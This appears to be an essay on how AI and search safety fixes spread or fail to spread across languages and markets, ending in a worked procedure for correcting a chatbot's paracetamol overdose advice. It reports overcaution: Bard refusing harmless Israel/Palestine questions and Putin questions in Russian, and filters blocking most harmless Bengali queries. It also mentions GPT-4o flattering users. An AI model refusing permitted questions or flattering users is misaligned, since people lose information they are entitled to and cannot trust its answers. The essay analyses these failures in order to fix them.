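On 4 June 2021, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, Microsoft's search engine Bing stopped showing images to users outside China who searched for "tank man", the unidentified man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. The Business Standard's *Microsoft says error led to no matching Bing images* describes a search that returned only pictures of tanks elsewhere in the world. DuckDuckGo, which licenses results from Microsoft, had similar problems, while Google still showed the photograph. Microsoft blamed "an accidental human error", according to Hong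 Kong Free Press (2021).

Unlike Google, Bing operates in China and censors results there to comply with local law, according to South China Morning Post's *Iconic Tiananmen crackdown image ‘Tank Man’ briefly disappeared from Bing*. A Chinese rule accidentally applied worldwide would explain the image's disappearance, but Microsoft's statement doesn't confirm this.

Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) offers much stronger evidence of a leak. In December 2021, the researchers tested Bing's autosuggestions, the searches it proposes as someone types, with almost 105,000 people's names from English and Chinese Wikipedia. They entered each name three ways: without its last letter, in full, and followed by a space. They counted a name as censored if people in the region being tested had searched for it at least 35 times in the previous six months but Bing never suggested it.

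With Bing set to English and the United States, 32 names in Chinese characters met this definition. Thirty of them (94%) were politically sensitive in China, compared with 11 of 120 randomly chosen uncensored names (9%). Among names in Latin letters, only 11 of 641 censored names and one of 120 uncensored ones were politically sensitive in China, too few for a reliable comparison. Among only the Chinese names in Latin letters, all eight censored names were politically sensitive, compared with 18 of 120 uncensored ones. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in a million tests.

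The researchers later tried every date of the year, and "june fourth" was the only one for which the American version of Bing offered no suggestions. Citizen Lab saw "no legal reason" for censoring the names in the United States or Canada. According to Thubron's *Report says Microsoft is censoring politically sensitive Chinese names*, Microsoft again blamed human error.

This censorship spread further than many safety fixes do. It affected the search box in the Windows start menu as well as DuckDuckGo. Across 41 locales, Bing's American suggestions resembled those of its Chinese versions more than those of any other country, which suggests that the two shared some component. Apple's Chinese political rules for engravings had also spread to Hong Kong and Taiwan.

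These leaks are a reason to record why each rule exists, not to keep safety fixes local. If a filter entry is marked as a response to Chinese law, software can skip it in Canada. Companies can also separate their users. ByteDance runs Douyin inside China and TikTok outside it, and WeChat censors only accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers. Neither barrier is perfect. Citizen Lab had earlier found that WeChat used messages between foreign accounts to train its Chinese censorship system.

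Keeping a rule local is much harder if it is in the model's weights, because the weights are the same in every country. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused substantially more often and gave shorter and inaccurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it. If training produced these refusals, someone who downloads one of these models in Brazil gets them too.

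A rule that a company adopts only because of one country's law therefore belongs outside the model. Yandex, a Russian company, seems to enforce some restrictions this way. Euronews (2026) reports a test in which Yandex's chatbot, Alice, gave a correct answer and then replaced it with a refusal.

### One word in several markets

Even a rule that nobody would call censorship can do harm outside its own market, because an insult in one place may be an ordinary word in another. To deal with this, Meta bans slurs everywhere on Facebook and Instagram but decides which words are slurs separately for each market (a combination of countries and languages or dialects).

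Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* describes the process as of 2022. Regional staff study how people use a word and collect at least 50 posts that contain it, and policy teams then review the evidence. The company assigns posts to human reviewers by language and region, generally giving language more weight. For example, a French post from Argentina goes to reviewers for a French-speaking market.

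The Oversight Board, a body that can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, examined these lists in a case about Arabic. In November 2021 an Instagram account posted pictures of Arabic insults for effeminate men, with a caption saying the aim was to "reclaim" the words. After the Board took the case, Meta removed one of the words from its "Arabic" list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. A single Arabic list would have been wrong in one of the two markets, according to Meta's assessment.

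Local lists didn't prevent the mistake in this case, however. Meta allows people to quote slurs to condemn them, or to use them about themselves in an empowering way. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) reports that five moderators fluent in Arabic reviewed the post, and three decided that it broke the rules. Meta finally restored the post because an employee happened to notice the removal.

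The Oversight Board recommended that Meta translate its moderators' English instructions. Meta declined in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post*, arguing that translations of fast-changing rules could lag behind and lead to inconsistent decisions.

One market's slur list can also affect posts in other markets. If a post contains a slur in a different language from the rest of the text, Meta flags it for reviewers in every market. Reviewers who lack context then tend to treat the post as a violation. The Oversight Board could not tell from Meta's explanations whether a word on one market's list was in practice banned worldwide.

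Local lists can become outdated too. In January 2024 Meta added "tugeges" to its slur list for Swahili markets because it had concluded that Kenyans used the word to insult members of the Kikuyu ethnic group. The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* found that many people had come to use it for blindly loyal voters of any ethnicity. In February 2025 an automated filter removed a comment that applied the word to a politician's supporters, and a moderator rejected the user's appeal. Meta dropped the word from the list that July, after the Board asked about it.

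These cases support local word lists but not a local ban on slurs. Arabic speakers and Kenyans both need protection from abuse and the ability to discuss an insult without a filter removing the discussion. Meta can apply those two principles everywhere while people in each market supply and recheck the words on their own list.

### What a refusal takes away

Blocks also stop useful answers. Bing's filter hid suggestions for Dick Cheney and Dick Van Dyke, apparently because of their first name. VentureBeat reported that Google's chatbot Bard (now Gemini) refused all questions about Israel or Palestine in October 2023, even harmless ones unrelated to the war.

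A refusal does more harm when it helps a government hide information. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard about Russian, Ukrainian and American politicians in three languages. Bard consistently refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google Search had the answer. Its refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that Russian authorities had issued, according to leaks related to Yandex.

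The match doesn't prove that Google followed the guidelines, since a company trying to avoid controversy might block many of the same topics. But the effect was similar either way. Because the refusals depended on language, they could also affect Russian speakers in Berlin or Tel Aviv, where no Russian law applies.

One could defend refusals in Russian by arguing that the answers were less reliable. Urman and Makhortykh found false claims more often in Russian and Ukrainian. An earlier study, *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023), tested whether chatbots could tell true statements from false ones. Bing Chat gave no usable answer to 14% of prompts in Russian and 10% in Ukrainian, but almost always answered in English. ChatGPT answered more often in Russian and Ukrainian but made more mistakes.

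Yet this defence doesn't fit Bard's pattern very well. Bard was more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelensky. A safeguard against errors should have covered questions about these opponents at least as carefully as questions about Putin.

A simple calculation shows when blocking a whole topic is worthwhile. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *h* the harm that a wrong answer does, and *b* the benefit of a right one. For each question, the block prevents an average harm of *e* × *h* and loses an average benefit of (1 − *e*) × *b*. It does more good than harm if:

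*h* ÷ *b* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

Estimates of how often Copilot got election questions wrong in 2024 ranged from 5% to 37%. At a 5% error rate, blocking election questions is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good. At 37%, the threshold drops to 1.7 times. The same block could therefore make sense in a language where the model is often wrong but be excessive in one where it is reliable.

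A correct answer about Putin is probably also worth more to someone who has few other places to find it. Euronews notes that sanctions and regulation have significantly restricted access to Western AI models in Russia. Russian state censorship heavily influences Yandex.

This argument applies mainly to how broad a block should be. If a block stops too many good answers in English, the company should narrow it in English. Leaving it out of Portuguese doesn't help English speakers. A company can reasonably leave a block out of one language if it has measured the error rate there and found it low. Microsoft has published no such reason for Copilot's weak election block in German. A high rate of non-answers also doesn't show that people are well protected, as the evasive replies in Zulu illustrated.

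### Law, meaning and facts

These cases suggest deciding how far a fix should extend by asking whether the harm depends on local law, local meaning or local facts.

| The harm depends on | Where the fix should apply | What should trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Local law alone | Only where that law applies | The user's location |
| Local meaning | Everywhere, with different words or examples for each market | The dialect and context of the text |
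| Local facts | Everywhere, with the right facts for each place | The place the question is about |
| None of these | Everywhere, in the same form | The harmful content itself |

The choice of trigger matters because companies often use a person's language or location as the trigger for all four. Suppose a German citizen living in Madrid asks in Spanish when Germany votes. The answer doesn't depend on the language or the city, so a correction that works only in German, or only in Germany, will miss this voter.

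A company should consider the law last. Many harmful things are illegal somewhere, so a team that starts with the law may treat a general harm as a local one. The team should first ask whether the model's answer would still hurt someone if no law prohibited it, much as Meta checks its own rules before national law.

The test only determines how far a legal restriction should extend. A company still has to decide whether to obey the law. Citizen Lab noted in 2022 that Facebook and Twitter did not comply with China's censorship rules, and China blocks both.

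"Local facts" should also mean only facts about a place, such as its emergency number, not whatever most people there believe. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT, Claude and Gemini to assess 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Across 67,200 responses, the models' agreement with pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian framings differed by language. Some of those statements may be matters of opinion. But who attacked a particular city doesn't depend on the language of the question, so a company shouldn't defend different answers as local adaptation.

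### Applying the test to four fixes

| Fix | Global | Adapted | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical range | No range without the context a patient needs to interpret it | Units, laboratory ranges and where to get help | Only restrictions that national law places on medical advice |
| Wrong election date | The correct date of that election, in every language | The official source for each election | Legal limits, such as a ban on publishing polls just before a vote |
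| Slur | The ban on abuse, and the exceptions for discussing or reclaiming a word | The list of words, by market and dialect | Words that are banned only by a national law |
| Sexualised images of real people | A block on making them without consent | The phrases and kinds of image the filter has to recognise | Extra legal duties, such as reporting to an authority |

Liver-test ranges show why a global fix may still need local data. Google's liver-test summaries could falsely reassure a patient in any country, so the fix should reach every language. But for bilirubin, one of the substances measured in a liver test, American laboratories usually report milligrams per decilitre, with a typical upper limit of about 1.2, while British ones usually report micromoles per litre, with a limit of about 21. A company that copied "1.2" into its British answers without converting it would make healthy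 people think they were seriously ill.

**The election date** is the easiest of the four cases because the correct date is the same for everyone who asks. A block on all election questions is harder to justify globally, since its value depends on how often the product is wrong in each language. A company could correct the date everywhere and keep a broader block only where tests show it is still needed.

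Slurs are difficult to filter by market when people live outside the market where a word is offensive. If a Moroccan in Montreal receives abuse in Moroccan Arabic, a filter that relied on location would miss the insult because it would check a Canadian list instead of the Maghreb one. An AI product also has to distinguish between writing abuse and explaining it. Someone who asks a chatbot what a slur means should get an answer in every market, perhaps with a warning about how people use the word.

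AI companies should block **sexualised images of real people** everywhere, because a fake picture can humiliate someone whether or not it is legal where its maker lives. The user's location is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to block these images, though X used it for its limits on Grok.

What counts as sexualised varies from place to place. A bikini picture that is unremarkable in Rio de Janeiro could put a woman in danger somewhere more conservative. This supports a broad minimum standard, because the product usually has no information about where the woman lives. Such a standard would prevent some people from editing their own beach photos and a swimwear shop from altering pictures of its models. A company could allow these uses if it had a reliable way to verify consent.

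## What process would carry a fix to every language?

There is little official guidance on how a company should apply a safety fix in every language. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government AI institutes in nine countries and the EU, covers automated tests of what models can do but not tests of their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute reports agreement that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but says how to do so is an open question.

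One can still build a workable procedure from what security teams, fact-checkers and benchmark builders already do. An invented incident shows how the parts would fit together.

A man in Manchester with toothache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol he can take, and it tells him to take two 500 mg tablets every two hours. Over 16 hours, that is at least 8 grams, twice the usual adult maximum and enough to damage the liver. He sends the company a screenshot. The chatbot works in the EU's 24 official languages, and the overdose is equally dangerous whichever language the user speaks, so the company should correct the answer in all of them, using local drug names and tablet strengths.

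### Describe the harm, then look for variants

The screenshot shows the company one question in one language. If the company blocks only the phrase "paracetamol every two hours", it will miss an American who writes "acetaminophen" and a Pole who uses the brand name Apap. So the company first describes the harm in a way that doesn't depend on the wording, as the product telling an adult to take more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours or to take doses less than four hours apart. A pharmacist checks this description and adds the lower limits for children and people with liver disease.

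*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, scores systems on whether they identify the written rule that an unsafe text breaks. It accepts an answer only if three language models all classify the answer as matching the correct rule.

Security engineers who find a bug usually search the rest of the code for the same mistake, and the company can do the same. It asks about paracetamol in all 24 languages, using local names, on the website, in the phone app and through the API. It also asks about ibuprofen and other common painkillers. Where its privacy rules allow, it searches past answers, because people may have received the same advice in languages where nobody complained.

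Fact-checkers have a similar problem when a claim they have already checked in English turns up in Hindi. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 31 teams built systems to find the earlier check. Each system received a social media post and returned the ten closest claims from a database. When the post and claim were in the same language, the best system returned a matching claim for 96% of posts. When the languages could differ, this fell to 86%, so the system failed about 3.5 times as often.

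Language may not explain the whole gap, because the cross-language search also used a larger database of over 272,000 claims. Within single languages, the winning system did worst in English (92%), where it searched about 145,000 claims, and never failed in Malay, where it searched fewer than 700. Translating everything into English worked about as well as using a multilingual model. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues, 2025) covered 47 languages and got its best results when a language model re-ordered the first list of matches.

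The company could use such a system to search its stored answers for the claim that paracetamol is safe every two hours. The competition's 86% success rate doesn't measure the share of bad answers the company would find, because a search counted as successful if it found one correct match, and the company needs all of them. The search will also return good answers that warn against taking the drug every two hours, so someone has to check what it finds. Most of the cross-language pairs in the competition had English on one side, so the competition is weaker evidence of how well a search from Polish to Greek would work.

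Suppose the company finds the error in nine languages. In eight of them, including English, the website and the app cite the same health forum, while the API, which doesn't search the web, answers correctly. In Greek, the API gives the wrong interval too. The company has therefore found both a bad source and a wrong answer from the model itself. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on weapons and hacking from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately for this reason.

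### Block it quickly, and write down what the block covers

The same day, the company replaces all answers about paracetamol doses with a standard message. It gives the usual adult maximum, tells people to follow the leaflet, and tells anyone who has taken more to get medical help at once. The block recognises the drug by its names, and the company has reliable lists of these in 19 languages. It records the block in a register:

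| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Advice to exceed 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours, or to take doses less than four hours apart |
| Action | Replace dosage answers with a standard message |
| Covers | 19 languages, on the website and in the phone app |
| Does not cover | Estonian, Irish, Latvian, Lithuanian and Maltese; the API |
| Reason | Safety, not a national law |
| Owner | Medical safety team |
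| Expires | In 14 days, unless the owner renews it |

The fourth row is probably the most useful because it gives someone the job of finding the drug's names in the other five languages and warning the companies that use the API. Without it, the team could close the case believing that the block worked everywhere. The "reason" row would help prevent the kind of leak that seems to have spread Chinese censorship rules to Bing users in North America.

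The block also stops good answers, so it should not stay in place by default. But letting it lapse on day 14 would be dangerous if nobody had fixed the underlying fault. The expiry date should therefore be a deadline for deciding whether to keep the block, which should end only in languages where the lasting fix has passed its tests.

Whether the company should publish an entry in the register depends on the harm the block is meant to prevent. An attacker gains little from knowing that a paracetamol block is missing in Latvian, and a Latvian pharmacist who reads the entry could help. If the missing block covers instructions for making a weapon, the company should keep the entry internal, because an attacker could use it to learn which language to use.

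### Write test prompts in two ways

The company next needs questions that would expose the fault in each language. It can translate a set of English questions or ask native speakers to write new ones. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Eight used only native-written material and two used only translations. Most of the rest mixed these sources or added machine-written text.

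Translation can introduce many errors. In one project in the review, 71% of the Bengali translations and 36% of the Malay ones contained errors at first. After a language model and human editors revised them, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. During work on another benchmark, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe material and changed some unsafe answers. In the dosage case, a translation model might correct "every two hours" to "every four hours", which would make the test question useless.

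Even an accurate translation may not sound like something a real user would write. Mustafa and Wu describe an Indonesian study in which models that seemed safe on formal prompts gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and other local languages. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 did not account for dialects or mixed languages.

Native writing also has weaknesses. For example, about two-thirds of the contributors to one Arabic collection came from Egypt. The review's scores are also somewhat uncertain. A second reviewer gave the same score in only 51% of the cases both reviewers rated, although 92% were within one point on a three-point scale.

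The company needs translated prompts to measure the parity gap, because that means comparing languages on the same set of prompts. It also needs questions that Greek speakers would ask, to estimate how often they get a dangerous answer. Translated prompts can reveal faults early, too. If one produces a harmful answer and a native speaker confirms it, the fault is real even if the translation is clumsy. But if clumsy translations produce no harmful answers, that is much weaker evidence that the model is safe in that language.

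### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 5% of test prompts in a language still get a harmful answer. If the true rate were 5%, each independent prompt would have a 95% chance of a safe answer, and *n* prompts would all get safe answers with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at 59 prompts, where it is 4.8%. So if the product gives no harmful answers to 59 prompts, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

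Testing 24 languages takes 24 × 59 = 1,416 prompts, but the 95% confidence applies to each language separately. If the true miss rate were 5% in every language, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of them passed by luck. To be 95% confident about all 24 together, the company can divide the permitted 5% risk of error by 24, which leaves about 0.21% per language. Each language then needs 121 prompts, because 0.95¹²¹ is just below 0.21%, for a total of 2,904. This method, called a Bonferroni correction, holds even if results in different languages are related, as they probably are when one classifier serves them all.

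A 5% miss rate may be too high for advice that can kill someone. A stricter target takes about five times as many prompts:

| Miss rate to rule out | Prompts per language, each judged alone | Total for 24 | Prompts per language, all judged together | Total for 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 1,416 | 121 | 2,904 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 7,176 | 615 | 14,760 |

Even a product with a true miss rate of 1% would get through 59 prompts without a miss only 55% of the time, and through 121 only 30% of the time. One miss therefore doesn't prove that the rate is above 5%. The company can allow for one miss in a language by planning 93 prompts instead of 59, but it has to decide this beforehand. If it adds the other 34 only after seeing one miss in the first 59, the chance of wrongly passing a language with a 5% miss rate rises to about 7.5%.

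Testing three surfaces as well would make 72 combinations, and the same correction would require 142 prompts in each, or 10,224 in all. If the surfaces are supposed to use the same code, testers could use fewer prompts by running the full test on one and a short check on the others. If the fix were missing entirely from the phone app, and 30% of the test questions got a harmful answer without it, ten prompts would reveal the problem 97% of the time.

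### Why ten runs of one prompt are not ten prompts

The calculation assumes that each prompt is a separate draw from the questions people might ask. Suppose the fix always fails on one wording in ten, perhaps those that use an abbreviation for the drug. A tester who writes six questions and runs each ten times has 60 results. There is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of the six questions uses one of those wordings, in which case all 60 results will be clean. With 59 separately chosen wordings, that chance falls to 0.2%.

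Statisticians estimate how much repeated runs are worth with this formula:

Effective number of prompts = (*k* × *m*) ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of different prompts, *m* is the number of runs per prompt, and *ρ* measures how similar a prompt's results are across runs, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With six prompts, ten runs of each and a *ρ* of 0.8, the 60 runs give about as much information as seven independent prompts. If *ρ* is 1, they give as much as six.

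Repeated runs are still useful, because a question that gets a harmful answer one time in ten will often look safe in a single run. But the company should run repeats on top of the 59 or 121 prompts and not count them towards the total. It should be equally wary of templates, because twenty questions that differ only in the number of tablets are close to one question.

The result also applies only to the kinds of questions the prompts represent. If pharmacists in Athens wrote all the Greek prompts, 121 clean answers are weak evidence about what a teenager in Crete would receive.

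### Who should judge the answers

The best evidence on this step comes from joint tests by government AI institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two open models in ten languages. A full set had 699 prompts per language, and the institutes produced over 6,000 new translations. On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but on privacy questions they were weaker in English than in several other languages.

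A separate language model also judged each answer. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common disagreement, the model accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. For example, a chatbot could easily tell someone to ask a pharmacist before taking paracetamol, then recommend a harmful dose of two tablets every two hours.

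Such errors weaken the sample-size calculation. If an automatic judge detects only half of the harmful answers, 59 clean verdicts show only that the miss rate is below 10%. The company would need 119 prompts to rule out a 5% miss rate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For a dangerous dosage answer, native speakers can read all 2,904 answers, which takes about 97 hours at two minutes each.

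The institutes' next exercise tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report larger disagreements between human and automatic judges, from 15% to 41% depending on the judge and the language. They found no consistent pattern in safety across the nine languages. Some failures came from the translation, for instance when translators changed a name in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use.

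Seah and colleagues consider their 156 tasks per language too few for firm conclusions, although that is more than 121. Comparing two languages in which a failure is common takes far more prompts than showing that a failure has become rare. In English the agents behaved safely in about 40% of tasks, and with 156 tasks per language, the difference between two languages near that rate has a margin of error of about 11 points.

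Who runs the tests matters too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each of the three joint exercises published so far also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, annotated answers and later designed tasks, but no document shows it running a model. If the company's Maltese reviewers only mark answers that headquarters sends them, they can't follow up a suspicious one. They need access to the product and a say in whether the fix is ready in their language.

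### Choose the layer and set the thresholds

The company can remove the health forum from its search index, which corrects the answer in eight languages at once. But another website may contain the same mistake, and removing the forum doesn't fix the Greek error, which is in the model. So the company also adds an output check. A small model extracts the drug, the dose and the interval from each answer, and ordinary code calculates the daily total. One gram every two hours would be up to 12 grams in 24 hours, so the product blocks the answer. The company has to test the extraction in each language because, unlike the arithmetic, it depends on the language.

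It also adds the Greek case to the material for the next round of model training. This training doesn't reliably carry over between languages, so the output check should stay in place at least until the new model passes the same tests without it.

The extraction model gives each answer a score for how likely it is to exceed the limit. Suppose the company tries it on 100 dangerous and 100 correct answers per language:

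| Language | Threshold | Dangerous answers blocked | Correct answers blocked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.8 | 98 | 3 | Keep |
| Greek | 0.8 | 84 | 4 | Lower the threshold |
| Greek | 0.6 | 97 | 9 | Use, and look for ways to reduce over-blocking |
| Maltese | 0.6 | 90 | 35 | Add Maltese examples; keep the temporary block |

A lower threshold solves most of the problem in Greek. In Maltese, the model doesn't separate the two kinds of answer well enough for any threshold to work.

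Many safety benchmarks would not show whether a fix also blocks harmless queries. Mustafa and Wu found that only five of 27 benchmarks systematically measured this over-blocking. One of those five benchmarks tested filters that treat unusual text as a sign of an attack, and the filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages.

The company must set the thresholds using answers that are separate from the 121 prompts in the final test. Otherwise it could adjust the thresholds until all 121 passed, and the result would show little about how the product handles other questions. The final test should also run on the finished product with its normal settings, because the layers may interact.

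### Release, monitor and retest

The company releases the lasting fix in each language once it passes there, and removes the temporary block. The register now shows 23 languages with the lasting fix and only Maltese with the temporary block. The case stays open until the fix passes in Maltese too.

After release, staff regularly read a sample of dosage answers in each language. A random sample of all traffic would contain very few Maltese answers, so they should take a fixed number per language. They can also repeat the claim search every few weeks.

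A new model, language or surface should trigger a full retest, and so should a new drug brand name that isn't on the list. Each retest should include new questions, since developers may have trained or adjusted the product on the old ones. The Frontier Model Forum recommends regular updates and protected test sets, and warns that translated tests can leak into training data through their English originals. An outside audit found by chance that Copilot's election block had weakened within three months, so a company shouldn't assume that a fix lasts.

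### Cost, delay and unreliable translation

This testing would cost very little for a company with hundreds of millions of users, though it would be a lot for a small firm. According to Mustafa and Wu, one benchmark project in 28 languages paid professional translators between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. Suppose the company wants 2,904 dangerous questions and as many harmless ones across its 24 languages, and native speakers write ten an hour. At those rates, writing the questions and reading the answers would take about 775 hours and cost roughly $15,000 to $42,000, plus management and engineering. Later tests would cost less because staff could reuse many of the prompts.

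A company can't do this for every complaint. The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers, with full tests for some and a minimum level of safety for the rest. This is reasonable if every language gets the fix and the tiers determine only how thoroughly the company tests it. A harmless mistake, such as a chatbot that talks too much about goblins, may need only a few checks.

The best newer models have encouraging results, but these don't show that the expense is unnecessary. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety scores in English with their scores across four languages, including English. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four languages, so it averaged about 0.49 in the other three. The benchmark also covers only four languages and doesn't test the filters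 and search features around the models.

The procedure need not delay the first response, because the quick block comes before the tests. Native speakers can also work in parallel. At the same speeds, one person could write 121 dangerous and 121 harmless questions in about three working days and read the answers in one more. Finding a qualified person for each language may take longer than the work itself, so the company should have these people under contract before an incident. The company need not hold back the English fix until the Maltese one is ready, provided Maltese speakers have the temporary block.

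Unreliable translation is a good reason not to use translated prompts as the only proof that a fix works, but a weaker reason to avoid them altogether. A bad translation usually wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time when the company is searching for variants, but it could hide a fault that kills someone when the company decides that a language is safe. Native speakers should therefore check the translated prompts and write the prompts that the final decision depends on.

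### What companies are known to do

No company appears to have published a record of taking one fix through all of these steps. Companies do follow some of them, at least in part:

| Step | Closest public example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the harm without the wording | Meta bans slurs everywhere and keeps local lists of the words | This is a standing policy, not a response to one incident |
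| Look for variants | OpenAI found that a habit it had rewarded under one ChatGPT personality had spread beyond it | A search across languages |
| Block quickly | OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within about two days of finishing the rollout of the update that made it flatter users | A published expiry date |
| List what the fix covers | AWS lists the languages that each of its filters supports | A list for individual fixes |
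| Use native material | Meta's regional staff collect at least 50 posts before it adds a slur to a list | Tests of whether the resulting filter works |
| Set thresholds by language | None known | |
| Test in many languages | OpenAI tested its moderation model in 40 | Separate miss and over-blocking rates for each language |
| Retest | Meta dropped an outdated Kenyan slur from its list | It acted only after the Oversight Board asked |

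Companies may do more than they disclose. The Frontier Model Forum presents its recommendations as emerging industry practice, but it doesn't specify in its brief which companies follow which recommendations. Of the 27 benchmarks, Mustafa and Wu found only one whose makers reported using it in a live production setting.

Recent commitments are more about languages in general than about fixing particular faults. *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 60 organisations, including leading AI companies, have promised to work on shared data and benchmarks for languages that AI serves poorly. According to a press release, *AIM Intelligence unveils XL SafetyBench* (KBEW 98 Country), Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, helped shape a safety benchmark for ten countries. Both projects could supply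 test prompts and native reviewers, but neither description includes a deadline for carrying an English safety fix to other languages.
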